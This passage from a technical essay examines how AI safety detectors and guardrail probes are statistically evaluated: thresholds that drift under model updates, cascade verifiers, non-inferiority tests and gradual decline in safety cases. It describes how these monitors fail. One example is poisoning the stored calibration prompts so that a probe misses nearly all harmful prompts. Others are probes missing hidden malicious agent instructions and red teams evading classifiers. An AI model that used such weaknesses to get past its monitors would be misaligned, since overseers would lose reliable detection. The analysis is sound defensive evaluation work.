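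The gap between the two methods varied widely across datasets. The word-count model led by 0.316 on a dataset of legal questions, and the probe led by 0.260 on a collection of regulatory cases. Treating the 11 differences as the sample gives an interval of about -0.10 to +0.10 for the average gap. Sadhu and colleagues rightly say that the tie "is an average", and a company that monitors regulatory cases would get very different results from the two methods.

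### What a high AUROC can hide

AUROC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates, so the range below 1% gets only a hundredth of the weight. A detector could catch nothing at false positive rates up to 1%, catch everything at higher rates, and still have an AUROC of 0.99. A perfect comparator would score only 0.01 higher, so a non-inferiority test on AUROC with a margin of 0.05 can pass a detector that is useless at the airline's operating point.

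Less extreme versions of this occur in practice. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reused the high-stakes data of McKenzie and colleagues for a detector that combines activations with features of the visible text. The detector had an AUROC of 0.957 and, with thresholds set in advance for false positive rates of 5% and 10%, detected 64.2% and 74.2% of the high-stakes cases. In a test of AI agents that encounter hidden malicious instructions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 detected none of 38 unsafe cases at the threshold intended to give a 5% false positive rate. With so few cases, the true detection rate could still be as high as 9%, but even that would be of little use. Gao reports that activations substantially improved detection at low false positive rates in two of four settings, and does not conclude that probes fail in general.

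### A threshold kept through a model update

The operating point can also change while the probe and its threshold stay the same, for example when a company replaces the underlying language model with a newer release. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested 16 such updates between publicly available models and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons. They trained each probe on the old model, set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then applied both unchanged to the new model's activations. To reduce the noise from setting a threshold on so few flagged prompts, they repeated the calculation over 1,000 random divisions of the harmless prompts.

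AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. Five of the comparisons follow.

| Update | False positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat version, Aegis 2.0 data | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| The same update, WildGuardMix data | 9.5 | 71.3% → 89.4% | 0.970 → 0.967 |
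| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.0 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the largest case, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's ratio of 17.4 is an average of separate ratios, so it differs from 15.12 ÷ 1.01.) With 99,000 harmless messages, the airline's false alarms would rise from about 1,000 to 15,000. The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect, and the probe would have missed about 370 more of every 1,000 harmful messages. The updated system from the largest case would pass as non-inferior to the old one on AUROC at a margin of 0.02, with 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless test prompts.

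It is less clear how often this would happen to a real company. Eight of the ten increases come from the first group of nine comparisons, which are mostly updates from a base model (one not trained to follow instructions) to its chat version. Few companies would make that change with a detector already in use. The second group is mostly updates between chat models. There, the rate shifted by a factor of two or more in three of nine comparisons, and in two of those three the prompt format also changed.

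### Why the rate moves while the ranking holds

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but more harmless messages cross the threshold. Suppose the harmless scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so that 1% of harmless messages exceed it. If the update raises all scores by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is about 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and 15% exceed it. If instead the mean stayed the same and the standard deviation grew by a quarter, about 3% would exceed it.

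Shire and Kim tested whether these two quantities explain the changes. For each harmless prompt, they calculated

predicted score = new mean + (old score - old mean) × (new standard deviation / old standard deviation)

and counted how many predicted scores reached the threshold. They had registered this test before seeing the second group's results. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5%. A prediction from the mean alone did so in 73%. Many of these rates had hardly changed, which makes them easy to predict. On the 22 that had, the full formula succeeded in 17 and the mean alone in nine. The formula needs the new scores of the same prompts whose false positive rate it predicts, so it explains a change but cannot forecast one.

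The check that Shire and Kim propose avoids this circularity by using a separate set of stored harmless prompts. After an update, the company scores them with the new model and fits a normal distribution to the scores to estimate what share of harmless messages will now exceed the threshold. An alarm goes off if the estimated rate has doubled or halved. Across 156 combinations of update and layer in the first group, the check caught 91.8% of the changes that large and correctly passed 89.8% of the rest. A rule based on falls in AUROC caught 1.9% of the large changes. Counting how many stored prompts exceed the threshold worked about as well (93.6% and 88.6%), and a company might reasonably prefer it because it is simpler. Both methods need enough prompts, because at a 1% rate, 1,000 harmless prompts produce only about ten flags, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

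If the rate has changed, the company can reset the threshold using the stored prompts. Doing so brought the false positive rate back to within a few percent of its target in all nine comparisons of the first group. But the stored prompts have to be secure, because replacing ten of 1,000 with well-chosen harmful ones raised the new threshold so far that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

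A loss of detection also can't be measured on harmless prompts. The update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 left the false positive rate almost unchanged, but the detection rate fell by 4.6 points. With 4,000 harmful prompts, the interval on that loss extends at most 2.3 points either way, so the loss is not due to chance. Resetting the threshold does not necessarily restore detection. After the Mistral update from base to chat version, the probe with a reset threshold caught 62.6% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, down from 71.3% before the update, even though AUROC had fallen by only 0.004.

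### The measure a deployed probe needs

A non-inferiority claim about a deployed probe should compare detection rates and false positive rates at the threshold the company will use, with a separate margin and paired interval for each rate. Both detectors' thresholds should come from data outside the test set. AUROC suits claims about how well two detectors rank messages in general, or research in which nobody has chosen a threshold yet. Even a probe that only passes suspicious messages on to a detector that uses more compute has a threshold, though its false positive rate there may be 20% instead of 1%.

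Kramár and colleagues come close to this standard. They choose each detector's threshold on validation data, then compare the detectors on a different kind of test data. Their measure is a weighted sum of the false positive and false negative rates, with most weight on false positives in ordinary traffic. A single weighted error is convenient when the weights reflect how much each kind of error matters to the company. With other weights, a fall in false positives could hide a loss of detection, so the two rates should appear beside the weighted error.

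The claim also has to specify which harmless messages the detectors were tested on. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, transferred five probes and their thresholds to 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic. The probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad mixture of prompts, and they flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. On the matched pairs, they flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests. Their AUROCs also fell to between 0.701 and 0.860, so misplaced thresholds don't fully explain the errors. A security company whose staff analyse malware would get many requests like these harmless ones, so a false positive rate measured on general chat would be almost useless to it.

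For an AI agent, a report should also state whether the false positive rate is per action or per task. Gao notes that a probe with a 5% false positive rate per action would raise at least one false alarm in 40% of harmless ten-action tasks, if the errors were independent. Two probes whose rates differ by no more than one percentage point per action could therefore differ by several points per task. Gao also calculates that a company needs 59 independent harmless cases before it can set any threshold with 95% confidence that the true false positive rate is at most 5%. The same formula gives 299 cases for a rate of 1%.

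Finally, a comparison should report the discordant counts alongside both rates. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examined how rounding differences in a model's calculations affect probes. While the model was generating text, overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Similarly, a new probe can have the same detection rate as the old detector and still miss messages that the old one caught. An airline that cares about one kind of message, such as questions about blades, would want to know which messages the new probe misses.

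## A cheaper cascade that ties on accuracy and approves more false claims

A company with two detectors can combine them in a cascade, where a cheap detector decides the easy cases and passes the rest to an expensive one. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) describes a simulated cascade that costs a third as much as its expensive detector and has nearly the same accuracy score, but approves more of the claims it is supposed to stop.

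### How the cascade divides the work

Many chat assistants look up documents before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A verifier then checks whether the documents support each claim in the answer. It might stop the airline's assistant from promising a refund that the fare rules do not allow. The harmful items here are unsupported claims, so the detection rate is the share of them that the verifier does not approve.

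The cheap verifier is Jev 1.13, one of the models Brom audited. It answers "supported" or "not supported" with a probability, writes no text, and costs about $0.05 per thousand claims. The expensive verifier is GPT-6 Astra, a large general-purpose model from OpenAI. It costs $8.93 per thousand claims at its standard setting and $10.70 at a setting that allows more reasoning. The cascade handles each claim in three steps.

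1. Jev estimates the probability p that the document supports the claim. Its confidence is p or 1 - p, whichever is larger, so a p of 0.05 means 95% confidence that the claim is unsupported.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, Jev's verdict stands.
3. Otherwise, Astra decides.

Do Rosario and Atef ran both models on 495 claims that people had labelled, 45 from each of 11 public datasets. Of these, 297 were supported and 198 were not. The main score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims approved and the share of unsupported claims refused. They calculated it for each dataset and averaged the 11 results.

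If they had chosen the threshold that worked best on all 495 claims and scored it on the same claims, the cascade would have reached 75.82%. To avoid this bias, they used cross-fitting. They divided the claims into five parts, chose the best threshold on four and applied it to the fifth, repeating this until each part had been scored with a threshold chosen without it. The average score over 200 random divisions was 74.10%. The 1.72-point difference came only from tuning and testing on the same data.

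On average, the cross-fitted cascade sent 29.9% of claims to Astra and cost $2.92 per thousand. These averages combine two very different set-ups. About two thirds of the time, the procedure set the threshold at 0.80, which sends 17% of claims to Astra and costs $1.62 per thousand. A quarter of the time, it used the highest threshold available, which sends 65% and costs $6.43. A company would have to pick one threshold, and 495 claims are too few to show which is better.

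### What a lead of 0.27 points supports

Astra alone scored 73.83% at its standard setting, so the cascade leads by 0.27 points, with an interval of [-3.85, +4.15]. The cascade is non-inferior with a margin of 4 points but not 3. It does not count as matching Astra within 4 points, because the upper end of the interval is above 4.

Nobody had set a margin of 4 points beforehand, and it would be generous. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims caught and the share of supported claims approved. If a verifier lost 8 points on the first share and none on the second, its score would fall by only 4 points. A company that accepted this margin would be accepting up to 8 more approvals for every 100 unsupported claims. In their paper, do Rosario and Atef claim neither equivalence nor higher accuracy, and conclude that their sample cannot resolve the comparison.

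The score is also very sensitive to single verdicts. One dataset has only four unsupported claims, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the overall score by 1.1 points, four times the cascade's lead. By the sample-size formula, a test would need about 4,000 claims with the same mixture to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority within 2 points.

If "no significant difference" were enough to justify the cascade, it would justify cheaper options too. Jev alone trails Astra by 0.56 points [-5.6, +4.5] at less than a hundredth of the cost. Sending a random 31% of claims to Astra, instead of the ones Jev is least sure about, trails Astra by 0.47 points [-5.44, +4.41] and costs $2.81. Routing by confidence scored 0.65 to 2.51 points higher than random routing at the six budgets tested, but the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain at only one of them. The data therefore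 do not show that Jev's confidence helps decide which claims to pass on.

### The error that the average hides

The table compares the cascade with each alternative. The p-values include a correction for the 13 tests in the paper.

| Cascade compared with | Gap in balanced accuracy | Gap in detection rate | Corrected p-value for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, standard setting | +0.27 [-3.85, +4.15] | -5.08 [-9.09, -1.52] | 0.057 |
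| Astra, more reasoning | -0.01 [-4.15, +3.90] | -6.09 [-10.10, -2.53] | 0.005 |
| Jev alone | +0.83 [-3.36, +4.86] | +4.01 [+0.51, +8.08] | 0.459 |

The cascade approved 19.2% of the unsupported claims. Astra approved 14.1% at its standard setting and 13.1% with more reasoning. The 6.09-point difference between the cascade and Astra with more reasoning is still statistically significant after the correction, so the cascade is worse than that version of Astra at stopping unsupported claims. The 5.08-point difference from the standard setting narrowly misses significance after the correction.

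That narrow failure shouldn't reassure a buyer, because it is no evidence that the cascade matches standard Astra, just as there was no evidence of a match between the top groups in *BELLS-O*. Even on the uncorrected interval, the cascade would count as non-inferior on detection only if the margin were more than 9 points.

Approving an unsupported claim is usually the more serious error for a safety detector. If the verifier wrongly refuses a supported claim, the assistant can try again or ask a person, but if it wrongly approves an unsupported one, the user receives the error with an assurance that it was checked. *ExpGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard model for specialized fields such as finance, health care and law, calls the rate of missed harmful content the most critical metric for safety-critical uses. Similarly, *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight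 Large Language Models* (2026) notes that clinical decision-makers usually consider a missed case worse than a false alarm.

The published counts for Jev and standard Astra show how an average can hide such a difference.

| | Jev alone | Astra | Gap in points, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims approved, of 198 | 46 | 28 | -9.1 [-14.0, -4.2] |
| Supported claims refused, of 297 | 54 | 79 | +8.4 [+3.9, +12.9] |

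Jev is clearly worse on one kind of error and clearly better on the other. Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, so the differences nearly cancel. The same thing happened when Mamba and PromptGuard tied on a jailbreak test. The cascade keeps Jev's verdict on about 70% of claims, so it shares part of this pattern.

The difference may reflect how strict the two models are rather than how well they distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones. Jev approved 58% of all claims and Astra 50%, while 60% were supported. A company could make Jev stricter by requiring a higher probability before it approves a claim. The cascade's threshold was set by cross-fitting to maximize balanced accuracy, but a company more concerned about wrong approvals could set a different one. At the highest threshold, the cascade approved 27 unsupported claims to Astra's 28 and still cost less ($6.43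 per thousand), but that threshold would need testing on new claims.

### How to test for dominance

Dominance requires superiority on at least one measure that matters and non-inferiority on all the others. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes nearly the same rule at Spotify. The company releases a change only if it improves at least one "success" metric and is non-inferior on every "guardrail" metric, such as minutes of podcasts played.

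The non-inferiority tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the candidate must pass all of them. Suppose the candidate's true detection rate is 3 points lower than the comparator's and the margin is 2 points. A claim of dominance would be false, and the airline could make it only if the candidate wrongly passed the detection test, which has at most a 2.5% chance of happening. Requiring the candidate to pass more tests cannot raise that chance.

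Requiring a candidate to pass both tests does not justify making each test more lenient. A candidate exactly at the margin on two independent measures would pass both tests by mistake only 0.06% of the time. But a candidate might be at the margin on detection and far better on false positives. It would almost always pass the false-positive test, so only the detection test would protect the buyer. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) does not allow the significance level to be relaxed when a drug has to succeed on two outcomes.

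Superiority tests do need a correction, because a win on any one of them is enough, so each added test raises the chance of a false win. Schultzberg and colleagues divide the significance level by the number of measures that could show superiority. With two measures, each interval used for a superiority claim must extend 2.24 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. An author who names a single measure in advance doesn't need this correction.

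Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Approach to Simultaneous Testing of Superiority and Non-inferiority* that controlling the two parts separately is stricter than necessary, because a false claim has to pass both. Their method chooses one significance level for all the tests and has more power in their simulations. However, the level depends on the margins, so changing the non-inferiority margin can change whether a result counts as superior. They cite earlier statisticians who found this unacceptable. The simpler rule seems better for detectors because readers can check it from the published intervals.

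The cascade is certainly cheaper than Astra at list prices, so whether it dominates depends on the non-inferiority tests. The cascade fails the test on detection at any margin that a buyer of a safety detector is likely to accept. Spotify's full rule would also reject it, because that rule blocks any change that is significantly worse on some metric, even by less than the margin. Neither Jev alone nor Astra dominates the other on the two kinds of error.

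Requiring a detector to pass several tests makes it harder for a good one to succeed. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it will pass two out of two 64% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that it will pass ten out of ten less than 11% of the time. To keep an overall chance of 80% with two tests, each must have about a 90% chance of being passed. In the airline's earlier sample-size examples, this raises the number of harmful messages needed from about 1,200 to 1,600 and harmless ones from about 9,400 to 12,600.

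The two tests need not have equal power. Stark, Hesse and colleagues (2022), in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, divide the power between sensitivity and specificity so that a medical study recruits no more patients than it needs. The airline could do the same because harmless messages are much easier to find than harmful ones. With 97% power for false positives and 82.5% for detection, the overall power is still 80%. The airline would need about 17,700 harmless messages but only about 1,260 harmful ones.

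### When a weighted cost is better

Requiring dominance rules out any detector that makes more errors of one kind in exchange for fewer of another, even when the trade is worthwhile. The alternative is to weight each kind of error by its severity, add up the weighted errors for each detector, and test whether the candidate's total is lower.

Suppose 5% of the airline assistant's claims are unsupported and the study's error rates apply. For every 1,000 claims, replacing Astra with Jev alone would approve about 4.5 more unsupported claims and refuse about 80 fewer supported ones. A wrong refusal sends the customer to a member of staff, which costs $2, and a wrong approval costs $10 on average. The airline would lose about $45 from the extra approvals but save $160 on refusals and $9 in model fees. The net gain is about $123, with an interval of roughly $34 to $213, so the switch is worth making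 even though Jev fails the test for dominance.

This method's weakness is that people have to agree on the weights first. If a wrong approval cost $100 instead of $10, the same data would show a loss of about $286, with an interval from $27 to $545. The detectors break even when a wrong approval costs about $37. A vendor who could set the weights after seeing the results could therefore make either detector the clear winner. Brom argues that statistics can't settle which error is worse, and that the evaluator must decide this with whoever is accountable for the process. Schultzberg and colleagues say that designing a single criterion generally takes prolonged research and strong agreement within a company, and that one criterion may not suit all parts of a large business.

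Balanced accuracy doesn't avoid the problem, because it also weights the two kinds of error, and nobody chose those weights to reflect harm. If 5% of claims are unsupported, weighting the two error rates equally makes one wrong approval count as much as 19 wrong refusals. Averaging over datasets adds another distortion, because a wrong approval in the dataset with four unsupported claims counts 9.5 times as much as one in the dataset with 38.

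Even agreed weights can hide a serious loss. The FDA warns that a combined outcome can improve while its most important component gets worse, and it tells companies to examine each component separately. A buyer can require both a lower weighted cost and non-inferiority on the detection rate, with a margin based on the worst loss it could tolerate. In the airline's example, Jev would pass the cost test at $10 per wrong approval, but it would pass the detection test only with a margin of about 14 points, which the airline would have to be willing to defend.

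## How published claims are worded, and what follows when a detector is replaced

Two audits from 2026 measured how often AI researchers and companies claim more than their tests support. One covered leaderboards and the other covered compressed language models. Neither covered safety detectors, but the claims were of the same two kinds, that one system is better than another or just as good.

### Top places on ten leaderboards

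Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined the phrase "state of the art", which often appears in more than 30% of abstracts at a major AI conference. The claim usually rests on the highest average score over several tasks. Oh took the top models on ten public leaderboards, 20 on most of them, and checked for every pair whether the model with the better average also had three properties that readers tend to assume.

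- The effect size is the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the lead from task to task. A value of 0.2 or less fails.
- The win rate is the share of tasks on which the leader does better. A value of 60% or less fails.
- The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would cost the leader its place. A value of 20% or less fails.

The guard model JudiAct would pass two of these checks, effect size and breakdown point, but fail the one on win rate. It led its closest rival by an average of 1.49 points over nine benchmarks, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, so the effect size is about 0.34. No single benchmark determines which model leads, so the breakdown point is at least two in nine, or 22%. JudiAct won only five of the nine benchmarks, a win rate of 56%, which is too low to pass.

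Depending on the leaderboard, 39% to 75% of pairs failed at least one check. Across all 1,702 pairs, about 52% did. For each pair, Oh also ran a Wilcoxon test to see whether one model's leads across tasks outweighed its losses by more than chance would explain.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Pairs failing at least one check | Pairs with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 39% | 75% |
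| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 46% | 9% |
| TabArena (two-class prediction) | 30 | 61% | 44% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting, squared error) | 72 | 75% | 65% |

The last two columns measure different things. On the speech leaderboard, more than half of the pairs pass all three checks, but hardly any of the differences are significant because there are only eight tasks. On the forecasting leaderboard, most differences are significant, but many of the leaders win too few tasks or lead only because of a few of them. A system can therefore pass Oh's checks without being shown to be superior, or fail them and still have a real lead on the average. The checks mainly show whether a lead is likely to hold for a user whose tasks differ from the leaderboard's mixture.

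Oh argues that adding more tasks to a benchmark would not solve the problem, because the failure rates on HELM MMLU stayed about the same whether the comparison used seven subjects or all 57. This is partly to be expected, since extra tasks of the same kind narrow the interval on the average lead but do not make the leader win a larger share of them. Oh agrees that experienced researchers already know rankings are noisy, but points out that statisticians were giving the same advice in 2006 and the wording of published claims has not changed. Authors who hedge while their rivals do not are at a disadvantage, so Oh wants conferences to ask reviewers whether the wording fits the results.

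For a narrow or uneven lead, Oh proposes "ranks first on this benchmark" or "achieves lowest average error", reported with the win rate and effect size. A detector paper should also give the paired confidence interval, because both phrases can be accurate even when the lead is tiny. The top two models on HELM MMLU, for example, were only 0.07 percentage points apart.

### Sixteen claims that compression costs nothing

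Developers compress a language model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, which lets it run on cheaper hardware. They often release the compressed model with a phrase such as "negligible degradation". This is a claim of equivalence, like the claim that a cheap detector matches an expensive one.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) used rules fixed in advance to collect 17 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, and found 16 eligible. None of the 16 stated a margin or came with the item-by-item results needed to run a paired test on the tasks in question. Five gave too little information for Singh to judge whether the test was large enough.

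For the other 11, Singh applied a margin of 2 points and used public records of similar pairs to estimate how often the two models would disagree. Ten had enough test items. The eleventh, the paper that introduced the widely used compression method GPTQ, had 1,838 items and needed 2,010, though a slightly lower disagreement rate would have made 1,838 enough. The main fault was therefore the missing margin, since most of the tests were reasonably large.

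Even so, the required sample size is too small. Singh describes it as giving an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the two models are equally good, but the formula accounts for only one end of the interval. At that sample size, both ends fall inside the margin only about 60% of the time. Reaching 80% takes about 1.4 times as many items.

Singh's count also depends heavily on who picks the margin. When Singh used the largest difference each source had reported as that source's margin, the number of tests counted as too small rose from one to five. Singh later withdrew this reading because those differences were measured results, not tolerances that anyone had chosen.

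Singh also compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 public test records. In about 70% of the records, the test could show neither a difference nor equivalence within 2 points. In 145, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The published totals also imply that in 11 records the models differed significantly and were still equivalent within 2 points, so this combination does occur outside medicine, though rarely.

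Singh proposes that authors state a margin, run the paired test at that margin, report how many items changed along with the net difference, compare the number of items with the number required, and release the item-by-item results. These steps would all suit detector papers. Releasing the item-by-item results is the most valuable, because readers can then apply any margin.

### What reporting rules changed in medicine

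Medical journals faced the same problem earlier. CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomized trials, has had an extension for non-inferiority and equivalence trials since 2006. According to *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, authors should report the margin and how they chose it, the sample-size calculation, whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided, and how closely the patients, treatments and outcomes resemble those in earlier trials of the comparator. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* tells authors to keep using the extension until its editors have aligned it with the new checklist.

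A checklist can require a report to state its margin, but it has less control over how the conclusion is worded. *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology* (Ito, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 52 cancer trials that had failed to show non-inferiority. It found spin, or wording that makes a treatment look better than its main result supports, in 39 of them (75%, interval 62% to 85%), most often in the conclusions. Eight abstracts recommended the treatment without mentioning that the trial had not shown non-inferiority. All 52 reports appeared between 2010 and 2019, when the extension was already available.

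The closest counterpart to a detector paper in medicine is a study of how accurately a test diagnoses a disease. According to *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, about a third of such reports over-interpreted their results. The same paper cites a randomized trial in which spin in abstracts changed how readers interpreted the findings.

The evidence that checklists changed practice is mixed. Reviews find that over 90% of published non-inferiority trials state a margin. About half now justify it, according to *Non-Inferiority Trials*, compared with 30% to 45% in earlier studies. Drug regulators were asking for justified margins over the same years, so the checklists may not have caused the increase.

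Evidence that researchers chose the margin before seeing the results is much scarcer. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* looked at the public register where researchers describe a trial before it starts. Among trials from 2010 to 2015, only 3.0% gave the margin when they registered, although 94.2% of the publications gave one. Among trials registered in 2022 and 2023, 9.2% gave it at registration. If AI conferences adopt a checklist, it should probably include both the margin and a dated public record of it.

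### Five replacements that each lose a little

Suppose the airline's detector catches 95% of harmful messages. The airline replaces it five times, each time with a detector that is non-inferior to the previous one with a margin of 2 points. The detection rate could fall to 93%, 91%, 89%, 87% and finally 85%. The airline would then miss 150 of every 1,000 harmful messages instead of 50, even though "not worse by more than 2 points" would be true of each replacement compared with the detector before it.

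A fall that steep is unlikely, because a candidate exactly 2 points worse passes each test only 2.5% of the time. But a candidate only 1 point worse passed about 80% of the time in the earlier example with 4,700 harmful messages. Five such replacements would double the misses, even though all five verdicts would be true. Researchers who study updates to medical software call this slow decline "bio-creep", as Sunaryono notes in *BRIDGE* (2026).

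The remedy is to compare every candidate with the original detector on the same new messages. If the airline requires the interval for each candidate's difference from the original to lie above -2, the total permitted loss is 2 points however many replacements it makes. Each test still has up to a 2.5% chance of passing a detector that is more than 2 points worse than the original, so over five replacements the chance of at least one such mistake could reach about 12%.

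The airline has to keep the original detector running for this comparison, because stored verdicts on old messages don't show how it would handle new jailbreaks. It may also need larger tests, because a much newer detector will probably disagree with the original more often than with its immediate predecessor. If the vendor has withdrawn the original, the airline could instead divide the 2 points among the five replacements, giving each a margin of 0.4 points. Each test would then need 25 times as many messages, or about 29,000 instead of 1,200.

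Comparing each new detector only with the original can allow an earlier improvement to be lost. If the second detector was shown to catch 98%, a third that catches 94% could still pass, leaving the airline slightly worse off than with the original. The reference should therefore move up whenever a candidate proves superior, and never move down. The airline also needs a minimum detection rate that does not depend on comparison with another detector, because attackers may learn to evade both the original and its successors.

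A detector's performance can also fall between replacements as the messages change. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) adapts the non-inferiority test to check a classifier on new, unlabelled data. The method estimates accuracy from signals such as the classifier's confidence, then tests whether accuracy has dropped by more than a preset margin. The result is "suitable" if the test passes and "inconclusive" if it fails, so a failed test is not reported as showing that the classifier is fine. The method gives less reassurance about jailbreaks, because the detector may confidently label a successful attack harmless.

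### An acceptance rule that demands a gain

A stricter policy accepts an update only if it is an improvement. The simplest version accepts any update that scores higher on the validation data. But developers often use the same data to pick the best of many candidates, so the winner's score is partly luck. Sunaryono's BRIDGE rule separates choosing a candidate from deciding whether to accept it.

1. Divide 1,800 labelled examples into three parts.
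2. Choose the best candidate on two parts and score it against the current model on the third. Do this three times, so that each part serves once for scoring.
3. Pool the results and resample them 20,000 times to see how much the gain varies.
4. Accept an update only if the 5th percentile of the gain is above 0.005, which is half a percentage point on the usual measure, a weighted F1 score. Then choose the final version using all 1,800 examples.

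This margin sets the smallest gain worth having, whereas a non-inferiority margin sets the largest acceptable loss. Sunaryono scored the accepted updates on separate data and counted each one that did no better than the current model as a false improvement. The table gives the share of accepted updates that were false improvements.

| Data | Accept any gain | Accept a gain of at least 0.005 | BRIDGE |
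|---|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 19.1% | 10.2% | 1.1% |
| 1,400 synthetic tasks | 20.7% | 16.4% | 1.7% |
| 12 clinical tasks | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| 39 supporting datasets | 12.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| 11 two-class datasets from OpenML | 27.7% | 16.7% | 1.2% |

BRIDGE clearly does better than a fixed margin of 0.005, but a larger fixed margin is more competitive. When Sunaryono chose the margin using other datasets, it was usually 0.02, and false improvements were 5.8% on the new datasets and 4.2% on the synthetic tasks. That rule also accepted more updates on the new datasets, 31.5 per 100 decisions compared with 25.8 for BRIDGE. The best fixed margin, chosen after the results were known, did not differ significantly from BRIDGE except with the smallest training sets. The comparison is therefore unresolved, and the simpler rule may be nearly as good if the right margin can be found in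 advance.

All of this evidence comes from models that make predictions from tables of data. Each test covered a single update, so the evidence does not show what happens over a series of updates. Requiring an improvement should prevent bio-creep, but it would also rule out a detector that is equally good and cheaper. An airline that mainly wants to save money needs the non-inferiority test against the original detector.

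### How a verb enters a safety case

Some AI developers are starting to defend their safeguards with safety cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which is roughly a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. An overstated comparison matters more in a safety case because other claims depend on it.

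*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the argument for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. Classifiers check every request and answer. The developer pays a red team, testers who act as attackers, to get harmful requests past these safeguards, and measures how long it takes. A mathematical model converts those hours into an estimate of how many people would give up and how much risk remains. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk above a set threshold.

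Two of the supporting claims compare one set of safeguards with another. The first is that the safeguards the red team tested are a "conservative proxy" for those in use, which must therefore be at least as hard to evade. The second is that the developer will keep the safeguards in place or improve them. In both claims, the safeguards being compared keep changing, because the developer retrains the classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks.

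Suppose the developer red-teams one detector, then switches to a cheaper one because of a paper's claim that it "matches" the first. If the claim rests only on a non-significant difference, the new detector might be several points worse, and the hours measured in red-teaming would no longer be a conservative estimate. A small drop in a high detection rate makes evasion much easier. If every attempt had the same independent chance of being caught, an attacker would need 20 attempts on average to get past a detector that catches 95%, about 14 at 93%, and about seven at 85%. Real attackers reuse whatever works, so these figures are only a rough guide.

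"Beats" can also mislead, because a detector that wins on a public benchmark may still be easier for a determined attacker to evade, and the safety case depends on the attacker's effort. "Improved" needs evidence too, since retraining on yesterday's jailbreaks could improve detection of those while weakening detection elsewhere. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the evidence for this claim is the developer's written commitments and the judgement that no outsider is likely to remove the safeguards. The example does not include a test of each day's classifier against the one that the red team faced.

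Their example does have a defence against gradual decline, because the red team keeps working after release and the developer has a month to respond when the estimated risk approaches the threshold. In one of their simulations, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after the safeguards had failed completely. Continuous testing could catch a weak replacement if the red team finds the weakness in time.

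If a new detector is non-inferior within 2 points on the red team's own attacks, the developer could also recalculate the risk as though the detector were 2 points worse than the old one. If the risk is still below the threshold, the safety case holds without any claim that the two detectors perform equally well. If a detector is retrained daily, each new version should be compared with the version the red team tested rather than the previous day's, because a loss of 0.05 points a day would add up to 1.5 points in a month.

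### Choosing a detector without claiming that it is better

An airline can reasonably object to this caution, because it has to use either the old detector or the candidate. Suppose the candidate leads by 1 point, with an interval of [-1, +3]. If price and false positives are the same and switching is free, the airline should take the candidate. With a flat prior, the probability that the candidate is better is about 84%, so keeping the old detector until the interval excludes zero would mean using the one that is probably worse.

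Sunaryono's results support this view. On the 11 new datasets, accepting any gain led to 1,064 updates, while BRIDGE led to about 284. The average gain per update was 2.5 times as large with BRIDGE, but the simple rule's total gain was about 1.5 times as large because it made so many more updates. BRIDGE is the better policy only if replacing a model takes a lot of money or effort, or if a bad update does unusual harm.

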